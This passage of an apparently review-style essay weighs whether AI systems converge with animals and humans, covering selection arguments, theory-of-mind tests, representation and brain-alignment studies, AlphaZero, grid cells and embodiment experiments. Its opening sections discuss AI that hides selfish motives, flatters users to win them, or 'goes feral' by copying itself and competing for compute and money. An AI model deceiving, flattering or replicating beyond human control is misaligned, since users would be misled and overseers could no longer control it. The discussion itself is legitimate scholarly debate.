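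Boudry and Friederich consider the domestication of animals a better comparison. Breeders decide which animals reproduce, and this satisfies Lewontin's conditions as fully as life in the wild does. Yet many dog breeds are gentle and obedient, because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. Other breeds are fierce because their breeders wanted them to be. Boudry and Friederich argue that the outcome depends on what the selectors want, so they don't equate "domesticated" with "safe". They also argue that Hendrycks generalises about selection from cases where nobody is choosing.

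Hendrycks can answer that competition leaves companies little choice. Boudry and Friederich reply that aviation and nuclear power became safer in competitive industries because customers and regulators demanded safety. They concede that AI has a much wider range of uses and is harder to understand. But breeders did not understand how inheritance worked either, and they still produced tame animals.

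Boudry and Friederich may be too confident about what people can detect when they select AI systems. A user may not notice that a confident answer is false as readily as a breeder notices that a dog bites. Hendrycks lists merely appearing useful among the traits that could spread. Boudry and Friederich object that an AI system would hide its selfishness only if it were already selfish, so the argument is circular. Their objection is fair against stories about scheming machines, but not against Karpathy's account of flattery, because a flattering model can win users without hiding any motive.

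Selection by people can also produce traits that nobody chose, as the beak example shows. Boudry and Friederich mention that potato breeders sometimes ended up with poisonous plants. Selecting models for one quality could likewise change others, though not necessarily the ones linked in animals.

Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems "go feral", copying themselves without human control and competing for computing power and money, selection would favour those best at surviving and spreading. AI systems already do a growing share of the work of building their successors, but people still decide which models to train and release. If that changed, and copies varied and competed over many generations, AI would begin to face some of the pressures that gave animals their drives, and the evidence from animals would become much more relevant.

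## Tests of language models as a further case of convergence

A trained network that reached an animal's solution independently would support the convergence argument more than another intelligent bird species would, because it would share neither neurons nor ancestors with the animals already cited. Language models seem the obvious candidates because they can reason, plan and explain people's behaviour, and because gradient descent shaped them rather than natural selection. But they learned by predicting what people wrote, so they may resemble humans because they copied the products of human thought.

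### Sutton and Karpathy on imitation

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, said in a 2025 interview with Patel, *Richard Sutton*, that language models are "mimicking things that have a model of the world: people". He was referring to a model that predicts what will happen after an action and changes if something else happens, whereas a language model predicts what a person would say.

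Sutton also thinks that animals learn by trying things and seeing what happens, not by being shown the right action. "Squirrels don't go to school," he said. Patel objected that people in the Arctic learn to hunt seals by copying their elders, because nobody could work out all the steps alone. Sutton accepted the example but considered such copying a small addition to the trial and error that people share with other animals.

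Karpathy answered in October 2025 with the essay *Animals vs Ghosts*. In the part that MarketNews reposted, he agrees that animals hardly ever learn from examples of correct answers, but he doesn't think they start from nothing. In his own interview with Patel, he gave the example of a zebra, which runs after its mother within minutes of being born, far too soon to have learned by trial and error. That ability came from evolution. AI developers can't rerun evolution, so they give a network a starting point by training it on internet text. Karpathy calls this pretraining "our crappy evolution". At OpenAI he had worked on an agent without such pretraining that had to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. It pressed keys more or less at random and found too few rewards to learn from. Later agents can do such tasks because they start out as language models.

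Sutton overstates his case about animals, since a young male zebra finch memorises an adult's song and practises until his own matches it. But the finch has to discover for himself which muscle movements produce those sounds, whereas pretraining examples are exactly what the model has to output. Karpathy may go too far in the other direction when he says people hardly use reinforcement learning for intellectual tasks. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, replies that they do use it, though his only evidence is that assuming this helps him predict himself and others.

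Karpathy and Sutton agree that a language model's abilities come from people, and this matters more for the convergence argument than their disagreement. Karpathy calls the models ghosts, "a kind of statistical distillation of humanity's documents" (quoted in the blog post *speaking with ghosts*). Sutton adds that language models are "not a good way to do science", because nobody knows exactly what their training text contained. When a model solves a problem, we often can't tell whether it worked out the method or the method was already in its training text.

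### Two ways to pass a false-belief test

In a false-belief test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, Anne moves the marble to a box, and a child has to say where Sally will look for it. To answer correctly, the child has to keep what Sally believes separate from what is true, which most children can do at four or five. In 2024 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported giving language models 40 tasks of this kind, each with control versions in which, for example, the person had seen the change. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do.

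This would count as convergence if people and models each acquired the ability because they faced the same problem:

people's ability ← the problem of predicting others → the model's ability

But the ability may instead have reached the model through people:

the problem of predicting others → people's ability → human text → the model's ability

Passing the test hardly helps us choose between these diagrams. Suppose a model would have a 95% chance of passing if the first were right and a 90% chance if the second were. Passing then favours the first by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06 to 1, so someone who began with even odds should be 51% confident in the first. These numbers are invented, but any plausible ones would give a similar result, since human writing is full of people who are mistaken.

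Both diagrams can also be partly true. To predict the next line of a detective story, a model has to keep track of who knows what, and it might develop its own way of doing so. It would then have solved a real problem rather than memorised an answer, but the problem was in the text only because the writers could already track beliefs.

Better evidence would come from cases where the two diagrams predict different results. One approach is to change a familiar test so that the usual answer is wrong. In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman described a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate", but made the bag transparent. GPT-3.5 still answered that a person looking at the bag would expect chocolate. Newer models answer many such altered tests correctly, but their training text may include Ullman's paper.

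Another approach is to train a network without any human text. In 2018 Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network to predict the behaviour of simple artificial agents by observing them move around a simulated grid. The agents could see only part of the grid. When an object moved while an agent couldn't see it, the network predicted that the agent would act on its outdated belief. This supports the first diagram much better than GPT-4's score does, because the network had only behaviour to learn from. However, the researchers designed a small world in which tracking beliefs was useful, and gave the network separate parts for an agent's general character and its current state of mind.

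### Similar representations in different models

Language models can easily copy behaviour from text, so some researchers look inside the models instead. A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, its representation of that input. The numbers in two networks can't be compared directly, but researchers can check whether inputs with similar representations in one network also have similar representations in the other.

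Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, did this by finding each item's ten nearest neighbours in both networks and counting how many appeared on both lists. If two of the ten do, the item scores 0.2. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on many tasks were more alike than those that did badly. Huh and colleagues then compared language models with vision models, using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its arrangement of the captions resembled a vision model's arrangement of the pictures.

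Huh and colleagues propose that all these networks are converging on the same statistical model of reality. Each new task rules out some representations, so few work for many tasks. Larger networks are more likely to find one of those, and training tends to favour simple solutions. If they are right, the world itself is the common cause in the first diagram. But they also point out that agreement between language and vision models reached only 0.16 out of 1, and that researchers who want human-like systems may be steering AI towards human-like representations.

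*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) later showed that some similarity scores rise with the size of the networks even when the networks have nothing in common. Networks with longer lists of numbers score higher by chance. Deeper networks also have more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers usually report the best match among them. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and kept only the similarity that exceeded what the shuffled data produced. On one widely used measure of overall similarity, the correlation with language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. On the nearest-neighbour measure, it stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks are converging on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart items are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation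 Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that the measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, which makes the contrast harder to interpret.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that the remaining agreement is very detailed. In a set of 1,024 items, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other vehicle. With 15 million items, a vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car. Agreement on the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models trained on the same type of data kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62 in comparably large sets, so the larger set alone doesn't explain the drop. Agreement on the nearest 1% of items held steady, which suggests that text and image models share broad categories but organise the details differently. Recent language models no longer follow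 the upward trend when Koepke and colleagues rank them by reasoning ability.

Even the shared categories needn't come directly from the world. Koepke and colleagues say we should expect them given overlapping internet data. People choose many of the same things to photograph and to write about.

Colour is one of the better cases of convergence. Huh and colleagues report that language models arrange colour words much as people perceive the colours. The models could have learned this arrangement from human writing, but the researchers got roughly the same one from how often colours occur near each other in photographs, without using any text. This favours the explanation that language models and human perception both reflect how colours occur in the world. The evidence from photographs isn't completely independent of human biology, though, because cameras record red, green and blue to suit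 human vision.

### Comparisons with brain recordings

Researchers also compare models with brains directly. They play a story to people in a scanner, give the same text to a language model, and fit a formula that predicts brain activity from the model's internal numbers. They then test the formula on a part of the story they didn't use to fit it. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity, often divided by a ceiling that reflects how well different people's recordings agree.

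Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology*, applied this method to 112 people who had listened to *The Little Prince* in English, Chinese or French. Two of the models they compared, LLaMA-2 and Baichuan2, have the same design and size but were trained on different mixtures of languages.

| Model | English listeners | Chinese listeners | French listeners |
|---|---|---|---|
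| LLaMA-2 (about 90% English text) | 85% | 50% | 70% |
| Baichuan2 (about 55% Chinese text) | 59% | 85% | 54% |
| XLM-R (many languages) | 83% | 82% | 81% |

*Scores as a share of the ceiling.*

Each model predicted brain activity best in the language that dominated its training. LLaMA-2 did better on the English recordings than on the Chinese ones, and Baichuan2 did the reverse. Each group of listeners was in a different country and used a different scanner, but those differences can't explain the reversal. The resemblance between model and brain seems to depend heavily on the model's training text, which counts against the idea that any sufficiently capable language network ends up equally brain-like. This doesn't prove that models copied human thought, since Chinese speakers also had to learn Chinese from other people.

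A high score can also have a simple explanation. Feghhi, Hadidi and Song (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, found that sentence length, a sentence's position in the text, and fixed representations of individual words accounted for most of the scores on one dataset. Earlier researchers had been surprised that even untrained models could predict brain activity, but Feghhi and colleagues found that those models predicted nothing beyond what sentence length and position already predicted.

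*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) set a much stricter standard. A model had to beat controls such as scrambled or time-shifted versions of its own features, reproduce the pattern of similarities between brains, and lose accuracy in the expected places when Jia removed a particular kind of information. None of the 146 comparisons passed. Repeated brain recordings passed the similarity-pattern test in one dataset, so that test could detect a real resemblance, but recordings from different people failed it in another. Because Jia reanalysed data already processed by others and required success on every test at once, the result is better evidence that prediction scores are insufficient to show a resemblance than that no resemblance exists.

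Other results suggest that the resemblance is real but limited. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) found a resemblance in Mandarin, English and French. If brains and models shared the computation of predicting the next word, we would expect the layers of a model that predicted the next word better to predict brain activity better too, but they did not. The results fit better with brains and models sharing information about words and their meanings. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026), researchers trained models to become less brain-like while still predicting text, and these models did worse on tests of language than comparison models. So whatever the models share with brains is useful for language, but this result doesn't show whether they found it themselves or absorbed it from text.

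The evidence from vision is stronger. Dittrich and Kinne (2025), in *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency*, rely mainly on studies of macaque monkeys, in which the early layers of object-recognition networks best predicted activity in early visual areas, and later layers in later areas. The networks can't have copied the monkeys' way of seeing from their training photographs, because macaques did not take or label them. Dittrich and Kinne acknowledge that similar images, tasks and network designs might be enough to produce the match. They propose keeping the images and design fixed while varying how conditions change during training. If their theory is right, the networks should resemble brains more as those changes become more like the ones an animal encounters.

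### Shared errors and missing text

Mistakes can be better evidence of where an ability came from than correct answers, which any competent system will give. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues examined more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

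Shashwat Goel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). They adjusted for the fact that accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. The basic form of this adjustment is

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two unrelated models are each right 90% of the time, we should expect both to be right or both to be wrong on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of questions. If they match on 91%, their similarity is 0.09/0.18 = 0.5. Goel's version also uses the probabilities the models give each wrong answer. More capable models made more similar mistakes by this measure too.

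Some of this similarity may come from the questions. A hard question often has one especially tempting wrong answer. And when the answer key itself is wrong, good models will all be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer, which inflates the correlation most for the best models. Even so, a hundred language models should not count as a hundred independent cases. If the correlation between them as evidence were 0.8, the formula for correlated cases would give at most 1.25 independent cases, however many models were tested.

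Shared errors show that the models depend on something in common, but not that it is human text. Researchers can test this by changing the text. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological weapons before training models with 6.9 billion weights. The models lacked that knowledge, and extensive later training on such material did not fully restore it. Their other abilities did not noticeably suffer. They could still use the information when someone put it in their input, so the removed documents would have supplied the facts but not the ability to use them.

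Kanishka Misra and Kyle Mahowald (2024) removed something subtler from the training text, the unusual English construction in "a beautiful five days". Models trained without it still learned that it was more acceptable than scrambled versions, but they learned this less well when the researchers also removed related phrases such as "a few days". The models had generalised from other things people had written. A comparable test for false beliefs would have to remove nearly everything people write about being mistaken, lying or keeping secrets, which would include most fiction.

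How often a task appears in human text also affects performance. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Thomas McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode messages in which every letter had been shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It succeeded 51% of the time when the hidden message was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was unlikely. The decoding procedure is the same in both cases, so a system that simply followed it should have done about equally well on both.

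### AlphaZero and artificial grid cells

Systems that learn without human examples avoid most of these problems. DeepMind's AlphaZero started with the rules of chess and random weights. For each position, its network estimates the result of the game, v, and gives each possible move a probability, p. A search through possible continuations then produces better move probabilities, π. Apart from a small penalty on large weights, training minimises

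L = (z − v)² − Σ π ln p

where z is the actual result and the sum runs over the possible moves. Every number in the formula comes from AlphaZero's own games, and none from a human player.

In 2022 Thomas McGrath and colleagues reported that AlphaZero's network represented many concepts that human chess players use, such as the safety of the king and the value of the pieces, but that its choice of openings developed differently. Human players began with a narrow range and broadened it over centuries, while AlphaZero tried many first moves and then settled on a few. AlphaGo Zero, its predecessor for Go, learned "ladders" only late in its training, although human beginners learn these long capturing sequences early.

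Sutton takes AlphaZero's success as a reason to leave human knowledge out, since it became stronger than earlier versions that had used human games. According to TBPN Digest's *Andrej Karpathy weighs in on whether LLMs are truly bitter lesson compliant* (2025), Karpathy is less impressed because Go is a closed game with fixed rules. His objection limits what we can infer about intelligence in general, but it doesn't make AlphaZero less independent of human games. A more serious limit for this report is that AlphaZero converged with human players, and other animals don't play chess.

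Navigation allows a closer comparison with animals. Grid cells, first found in rats, are neurons that fire when the animal is at any of many places arranged in a triangular lattice. In 2018 Andrea Banino and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network to track position from speed and direction signals. About a quarter of the units in one layer developed grid-like firing, although the researchers had not specified it. An agent that used this network could take shortcuts through simulated mazes.

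This resemblance to part of a mammal's brain was less independent than it looked, because the training target contained information about brains. The network was trained to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells and head-direction cells, two other kinds of neuron found in rats, rather than to report its position as coordinates. The grid pattern also appeared only when the researchers randomly silenced units during training.

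In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete trained large numbers of such models with different designs and settings. Most learned to track position, but few developed grid-like units. Those that did usually had simulated place cells of a particular shape, and the grids tended to vanish when the place cells became more realistic, with varied sizes and several firing locations each. Ben Sorscher and colleagues, who had built some of the earlier models, replied that their theory had already predicted which conditions would produce grids. That may support the models as explanations of grid cells, but it doesn't help the convergence argument much, because if navigation by itself favoured grid cells, most networks that learned to navigate should have developed them.

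### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

Since 2025, developers have used much more reinforcement learning to train language models. This could make the models more like AlphaZero, since a reward for a correct proof or a working program doesn't depend on whether a person would have found the same solution.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, released in January 2025, is a useful example because its developers skipped the usual stage of showing the model worked solutions before reinforcement learning. During that training, its score on a difficult mathematics competition rose from about 16% to 71%, and it began to check its work and reconsider its approach. Its reasoning also mixed languages and became hard to read, which suggests that it was moving away from ordinary human writing. But it had started from a model trained on 14.8 trillion word fragments of text, which included many examples of people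 checking their work.

Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues (2025) tested how much the starting point matters in reinforcement learning and found that the rewards strengthened habits a model already had. They gave two small models, Qwen and Llama, the same training on a number puzzle. Qwen, which already checked its steps and sometimes backtracked, improved much more. Llama caught up after they first trained it on examples of those habits, even when the examples ended in wrong answers.

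Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) found something similar by giving models many attempts at each problem. A pretrained model that solves a problem in 1% of its attempts has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Reinforcement learning might raise its success rate to 80% per attempt without teaching it a new method. In Yue's tests, the models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems when each model had one attempt, but the original models solved more when each had many. Later that year, researchers at Nvidia reported the opposite after training for longer. Their model solved some problems that the original model failed to solve no matter how many attempts it had.

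Longer training on outcomes can therefore make a model less dependent on human text, mainly in fields such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. A model that solves a previously unsolved problem can't have copied the solution, though it may have assembled it from human methods. Abilities that this training doesn't reward, such as tracking false beliefs, remain about as dependent on text as before.

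### How much each system adds to the animal cases

The value of a system as a further case depends on the trait, just as the correlation between two animal lineages does.

| System | What it received from people or brains | Where it adds a case |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained language models | Nearly all their training text | Almost nowhere for traits that people show or describe in writing; slightly for internal organisation |
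| Language models after heavy reinforcement learning | The same text, plus tasks that people chose | Methods that the rewards produced and the text did not contain |
| Vision networks | Photographs, often labels, and some design ideas | Stages of visual processing |
| AlphaZero | The rules of a game and the design of the network | Solutions that the game itself favours |
| Networks with grid-like units | Simulated rat neurons as a target | A small part of a case for grid cells |

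AlphaZero is the most independent of these systems, and it comes close to fully supporting the claim that one problem can lead different learners to the same ideas. It is also among the narrowest. Language models have the breadth that makes people compare them with apes and crows, but they got most of that breadth from humans.

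## Rearing and grounding experiments: what a body adds

The people who wrote the text that trains language models all had bodies, and so did every crow, ape and octopus that biologists have studied. An animal can move and notice what changes as a result, whereas a model in pretraining only receives text. Many psychologists and philosophers think this limits what such a model can come to understand. They may mean any of three things:

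- *Necessity:* a learner without a body can't acquire certain concepts at all.
- *Cost:* it can acquire them, but needs far more data.
- *Content:* it acquires somewhat different concepts.

We can't test any of these claims by comparing species, because every species has a body. The evidence has to come from machines, or from animals and people who lack part of what a body normally provides.

The best-known argument for necessity is the symbol grounding problem. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition would lead only to more unknown words, never to a thing in the world. *Language writ large* applies this to chatbots, arguing that they completely lack sensorimotor grounding, the link to sensing and moving that lets people connect words with what they refer to. *Symbols and grounding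 in large language models* argues that this shouldn't disqualify the models in advance, since informed people disagree about how much grounding matters even in humans. It recommends looking for measurable differences instead.

### Kittens that walked and kittens that rode

In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in the dark, except for three hours a day in a small, lit carousel that held two kittens at a time. One walked around and pulled the other along in a carrier, where it couldn't walk. Both therefore saw much the same scenery moving past in much the same way.

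Held and Hein then tested the kittens on a visual cliff, a sheet of glass with a solid surface just beneath one side and a drop beneath the other. The kittens that had walked avoided the drop, but those that had ridden showed no sign of telling the two sides apart. The researchers concluded that animals have to move themselves to learn to guide their behaviour by sight.

In a 1970 follow-up, Hein and colleagues let kittens see with one eye while they walked and with the other while they rode. The kittens later avoided the cliff when using the first eye but not the second, so riding hadn't simply made them timid.

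Other researchers had trouble repeating the original result. In 1988 Walk and colleagues let kittens that couldn't walk watch toy cars race around a track, and these kittens learned to distinguish the deep side from the shallow one. So did kittens that could drive a small cart by lifting their heads. Kittens with as much light but less to attend to did not learn this. Held and Hein's passengers may just have been bored, and boredom could also explain the result with the two eyes. Still, the kittens that watched the cars could turn their heads, so they weren't entirely passive.

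Riding also seems to have delayed learning rather than prevented it. In another of the 1970 experiments, former passengers now free to walk needed more hours to learn to extend a leg towards an approaching surface. This is better evidence that active movement speeds up learning than that learning requires it.

To step safely or place a paw, the kittens had to learn how the things they saw related to the movements of their own legs. Kittens that had never seen their own paws would stretch them towards a surface but couldn't aim them. A learner without legs has no such relation to calibrate, so the carousel experiment is weak evidence about whether it could understand what a cliff is.

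### Chicks and networks in the same chamber

A newborn chick imprints on a conspicuous object it sees and tries to stay near it. Justin Wood's laboratory at Indiana University uses this behavior to compare chicks with networks given nearly the same visual experience.

*Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024) used data from 35 chicks that hatched in darkness and then lived alone in a white chamber with two screens. For the first week, the only object they saw was a virtual one that turned back and forth through 60 degrees. In the second week, one screen showed this object from one of 12 ranges of angles, 11 of them new, while the other showed an unfamiliar object. The chicks generally spent more time with their own object, even when the unfamiliar one was closer, pixel by pixel, to what they had seen before than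 the new view of their own object was.

To train the networks, the team copied the chamber in a video game engine and recorded what a virtual agent would see as it moved around. They trained networks on 10,000 of these images at a time, without labels. A simple classifier then used the networks' internal numbers to distinguish the two objects at angles the classifier had not been trained on. Across five training methods, it was right 69–83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of the networks that learned from the order of the images also did well and badly at the same angles as the chicks.

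Like the kittens that rode, these networks didn't control where they went or what they looked at, but the networks still learned to recognise objects from new angles. So a learner doesn't have to control a body to do this, though it may need the varied views that a moving body provides.

However, the headline scores overstate the networks' abilities. The classifier learned from labelled pictures of both objects over 11 ranges of angles, whereas each chick had seen one object over one range. When the classifier learned from a single range, its scores fell but stayed well above chance. With networks that had random weights, the classifier still scored between 60% and 76%, depending on the number of layers. Learning had a clearer effect in a small four-layer network, where it raised the score from 52.5% to 77.2%.

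Pandey and colleagues estimate that their largest set, 80,000 images, corresponds to about four hours of a chick's life, compared with the week the chicks had. They assume ten images a second and count half the time as sleep.

The same laboratory has also let networks control a virtual body. In *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023), agents moved freely around the chamber and were trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards they generated themselves. Only some imprinted, and agents with identical designs, raised in identical chambers, came to behave very differently.

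Control over a body therefore didn't make these networks learn as reliably as chicks. The agents faced a harder test, because they had to approach the right object, while the classifier only had to find the information in a network. But the result suggests that the chicks' main advantage was inherited. Evolution has narrowed what a chick is likely to learn, and the agents had no such guidance.

### A child's experience without the child

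In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera on one child's head. The recordings span the ages of 6 to 25 months and cover about 1% of the child's waking hours. The team extracted 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances from them. Training made the network's representation of an utterance more similar to its representations of frames from the same moment and less similar to those of other frames.

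In the test, the network had to match a word to one of four pictures. On 22 concepts in scenes from the child's own life, it chose correctly 61.6% of the time, against 25% for guessing. CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned images, scored 66.7%. When the researchers shuffled the utterances so that they no longer matched the frames, the score fell to 26.7%. On 64 kinds of object shown against plain white backgrounds, the network scored 34.7% and CLIP 99.4%.

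One of the network's mistakes was to associate "hand" with sand, because the adults in the recordings mostly talked about hands while the child was playing with sand. A child has much more information about hands, because it can feel and move its own at any time.

Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, got considerably more out of this kind of video. Their network receives one frame and a tenth of the next, taken a fraction of a second later, and has to fill in the rest, which requires it to infer what is moving and how.

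Although the network never pushes anything, researchers can simulate a push by shifting one small patch of an object in the picture and having the network predict what else would move. Whatever moves with the patch is probably part of the same object. Trained on 868 hours of video from 34 children and tested with methods like this, the network identified the farther of two points with over 90% accuracy. It also outlined objects about as well as several systems trained on human labels. A version trained on 132 hours from one child, or about 13 days of waking life, did similarly well on most tasks.

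This is strong evidence that a learner can grasp basic facts about objects without acting. However, the tests covered only fractions of a second and left out some things that children learn, such as that a hidden object still exists, or that a heavy object is harder to move than a light one, which they learn partly by lifting things.

In both studies, the training data also depended on a child's physical actions. Babies turn towards what interests them, pick it up and bring it close, and the camera records the result. Vong and colleagues acknowledge that their network benefits from this. A body may be very useful for collecting data, even if a learner without one can use that data.

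The claim that a body reduces the data needed for learning is harder to test, because children differ from networks in many ways. Vong and colleagues cite an estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, or at most 70 million by the age of ten. OpenAI trained the 2020 language model GPT-3 on about 300 billion word fragments, more than 3,000 times as many words. A body might account for some of this gap, but so might an evolved brain, patient adults or a better learning algorithm. When Aw and colleagues hid parts of both frames equally instead of hiding most of the second, their network did much worse on the same video, so the amount of data a network needs depends at least partly on how it learns.

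### Which parts of a concept text can supply

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared people's ratings of about 4,442 words with those of four language models on 18 scales. Seven scales, such as pleasantness and how easy something is to imagine, weren't about a particular sense or movement. Six were about senses, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it, and five were about parts of the body, such as how much they experience it through movements of their hands.

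People don't agree perfectly with each other, so the researchers used the agreement between individual people as their standard. The table shows the number of scales on which they found no sign that a model fell short of this standard.

| Model | Training data | General scales (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
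| Gemini | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Models trained on images agreed with people better than the text-only models did, mainly on scales related to vision. This suggests that training on images helps, though GPT-4 probably differed from GPT-3.5 in other ways too. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, found that GPT-4's ratings for taste matched individual people's about as well as people's matched each other's. GPT-4 cannot taste, and training on images can't easily explain this result, because taste was almost unrelated to vision in the human ratings.

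The poor results for movement could mean that these features depend on having a body or, as Xu and colleagues point out, that people rarely write about them. Few writers mention which muscles they use to sit on a chair. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes a study in which further training on some of the human ratings substantially improved a model's ratings for other words. The model improved without a body, so it had lacked information that people could supply. In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) ask how much sensory experience language already contains and whether researchers can separate the two.

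Ratings are a limited test of concepts. Models were instructed to rate, for example, how exciting "human beings think" a word is, so a good score shows that a model can predict people's reports. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) gave 21 newer models a freer task, describing the properties of abstract concepts. Their descriptions differed consistently from people's, with correlations of at most 0.37. The same models agreed with people more closely on ratings, and this agreement increased with model size. The models seem to contain more information about how people experience these concepts than their descriptions include, which supports the claim about content more than the claim about necessity.

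### What people born blind know about colour

Colour is a good test of what language can convey, because only sight detects it. If people born blind know about colour, they must have learned it from what others say or worked it out from other knowledge.

Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues (2021) found that blind adults know a great deal about colour. The blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow or stop signs red. But both groups thought two bananas or two stop signs were more likely to share a colour than two cars, and they gave similar reasons. The blind participants understood that colour depends on what kind of thing an object is and what it is for, even when they didn't know the colour itself.

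An earlier study by Kim, Giulia Elli and Bedny (2019) showed that blind people don't learn what animals look like just by memorising descriptions. Twenty blind adults and two groups of sighted adults sorted animals by appearance. The blind and sighted participants largely agreed about size, shape and texture, and disagreed most about colour, although sighted people find colour the easiest of these to put into words. The pattern of answers suggested that blind participants inferred an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it was.

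In 2016 Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza reported that people born with missing or very short arms could recognise and predict other people's arm movements as well as anyone else, despite never having made those movements.

All of these people had bodies, though. Their cases show that someone can do without sight or arms while keeping touch, hearing and the rest, but not that someone could do without all of them at once. Language models come closer to that extreme, but they learn from text written by people who had the senses the models lack. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that the models exploit this human grounding without having any of their own. If so, they avoid Harnad's problem rather than solve it. The distinction affects what a model can do mainly when a task depends on something the text doesn't cover.

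Bodies influence the content of some concepts. In the 1980s Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied a blind child who used "look" to mean exploring with her hands. When they told her to look up, she raised her hands, whereas sighted children wearing blindfolds tilted their faces upwards. In 2009 Daniel Casasanto asked adults to put a good animal and a bad one into boxes on the left and right of a page. Right-handers tended to put the good one on the right and left-handers on the left, although English idioms associate the right with good. These differences are small compared with what blind and sighted people, or left- and right-handers, have in common.

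### Puzzles without a body, and robots

Until recently, someone who thinks a body is necessary could argue that language models only repeat what people with bodies discovered, and would fail if they had to find things out by acting. ARC-AGI-3 tests something close to this with small interactive puzzles that resemble simple video games. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying actions and watching what changes on a coloured grid.

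When the ARC Prize Foundation released *ARC-AGI-3* in March 2026, it reported that people could solve all the puzzles and that the best AI models scored under 1%. By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the same setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to his *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

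This result refutes the claim that a system needs a body to learn unfamiliar rules by acting and watching what happens. The models needed a loop between action and observation, which a computer can provide without legs or eyes. The result doesn't show that they could have learned to do this without human text, which describes many games and experiments. It also comes from a grid, which has no friction, weight or parts that slip.

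Physical tasks are still much harder for AI. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind trained a model called RT-2 on web images and text together with recordings of robot arms. They wrote the arms' movements as strings of numbers that the model could predict like words. When they told it to pick up the extinct animal, it chose a toy dinosaur. It had learned what "extinct" means from the web, but it could only make the kinds of movement that were in the robot recordings.

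More recent models still show this split between knowing and doing. *EmbodiedLab* (2026) tested seven leading AI agents on 35 tasks in which they had to handle objects to find something out. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded on 41.4% of them, and four agents succeeded on fewer than 9%. On five of the tasks, the researchers also carried out every operation for the agents. Three agents' success rates then rose from at most 20% to at least 70%. Telling these three the method didn't help any of them. It seems they mostly knew what to do on those tasks but couldn't do it.

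About half of the strongest agents' failed runs went wrong after they had taken good enough measurements, so clumsiness wasn't the only problem. In 80% of the runs where they had to find the best design, they measured at most one design. More practice with a robot might teach them to be more thorough, but so might practice with simulated experiments.

The evidence from animals could also become more useful when robots handle objects. Any animal that moves has to distinguish the changes it causes from those that would have happened anyway. Insects, fish and mammals all do this partly by sending a copy of a motor command to sensory areas, so that the brain can discount the expected effect. A robot has the same problem, so step 3 of the convergence argument holds for this trait. If robots developed a similar solution in training, without engineers building it in or human text describing it,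 they would be a more independent case of convergence than any chatbot.

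## Experiments on learning over a lifetime

A crow gets better at handling twigs because practice changes its brain. Most AI models, including many that control robots, don't change with use because their developers freeze the weights at release.

### How brains keep changing

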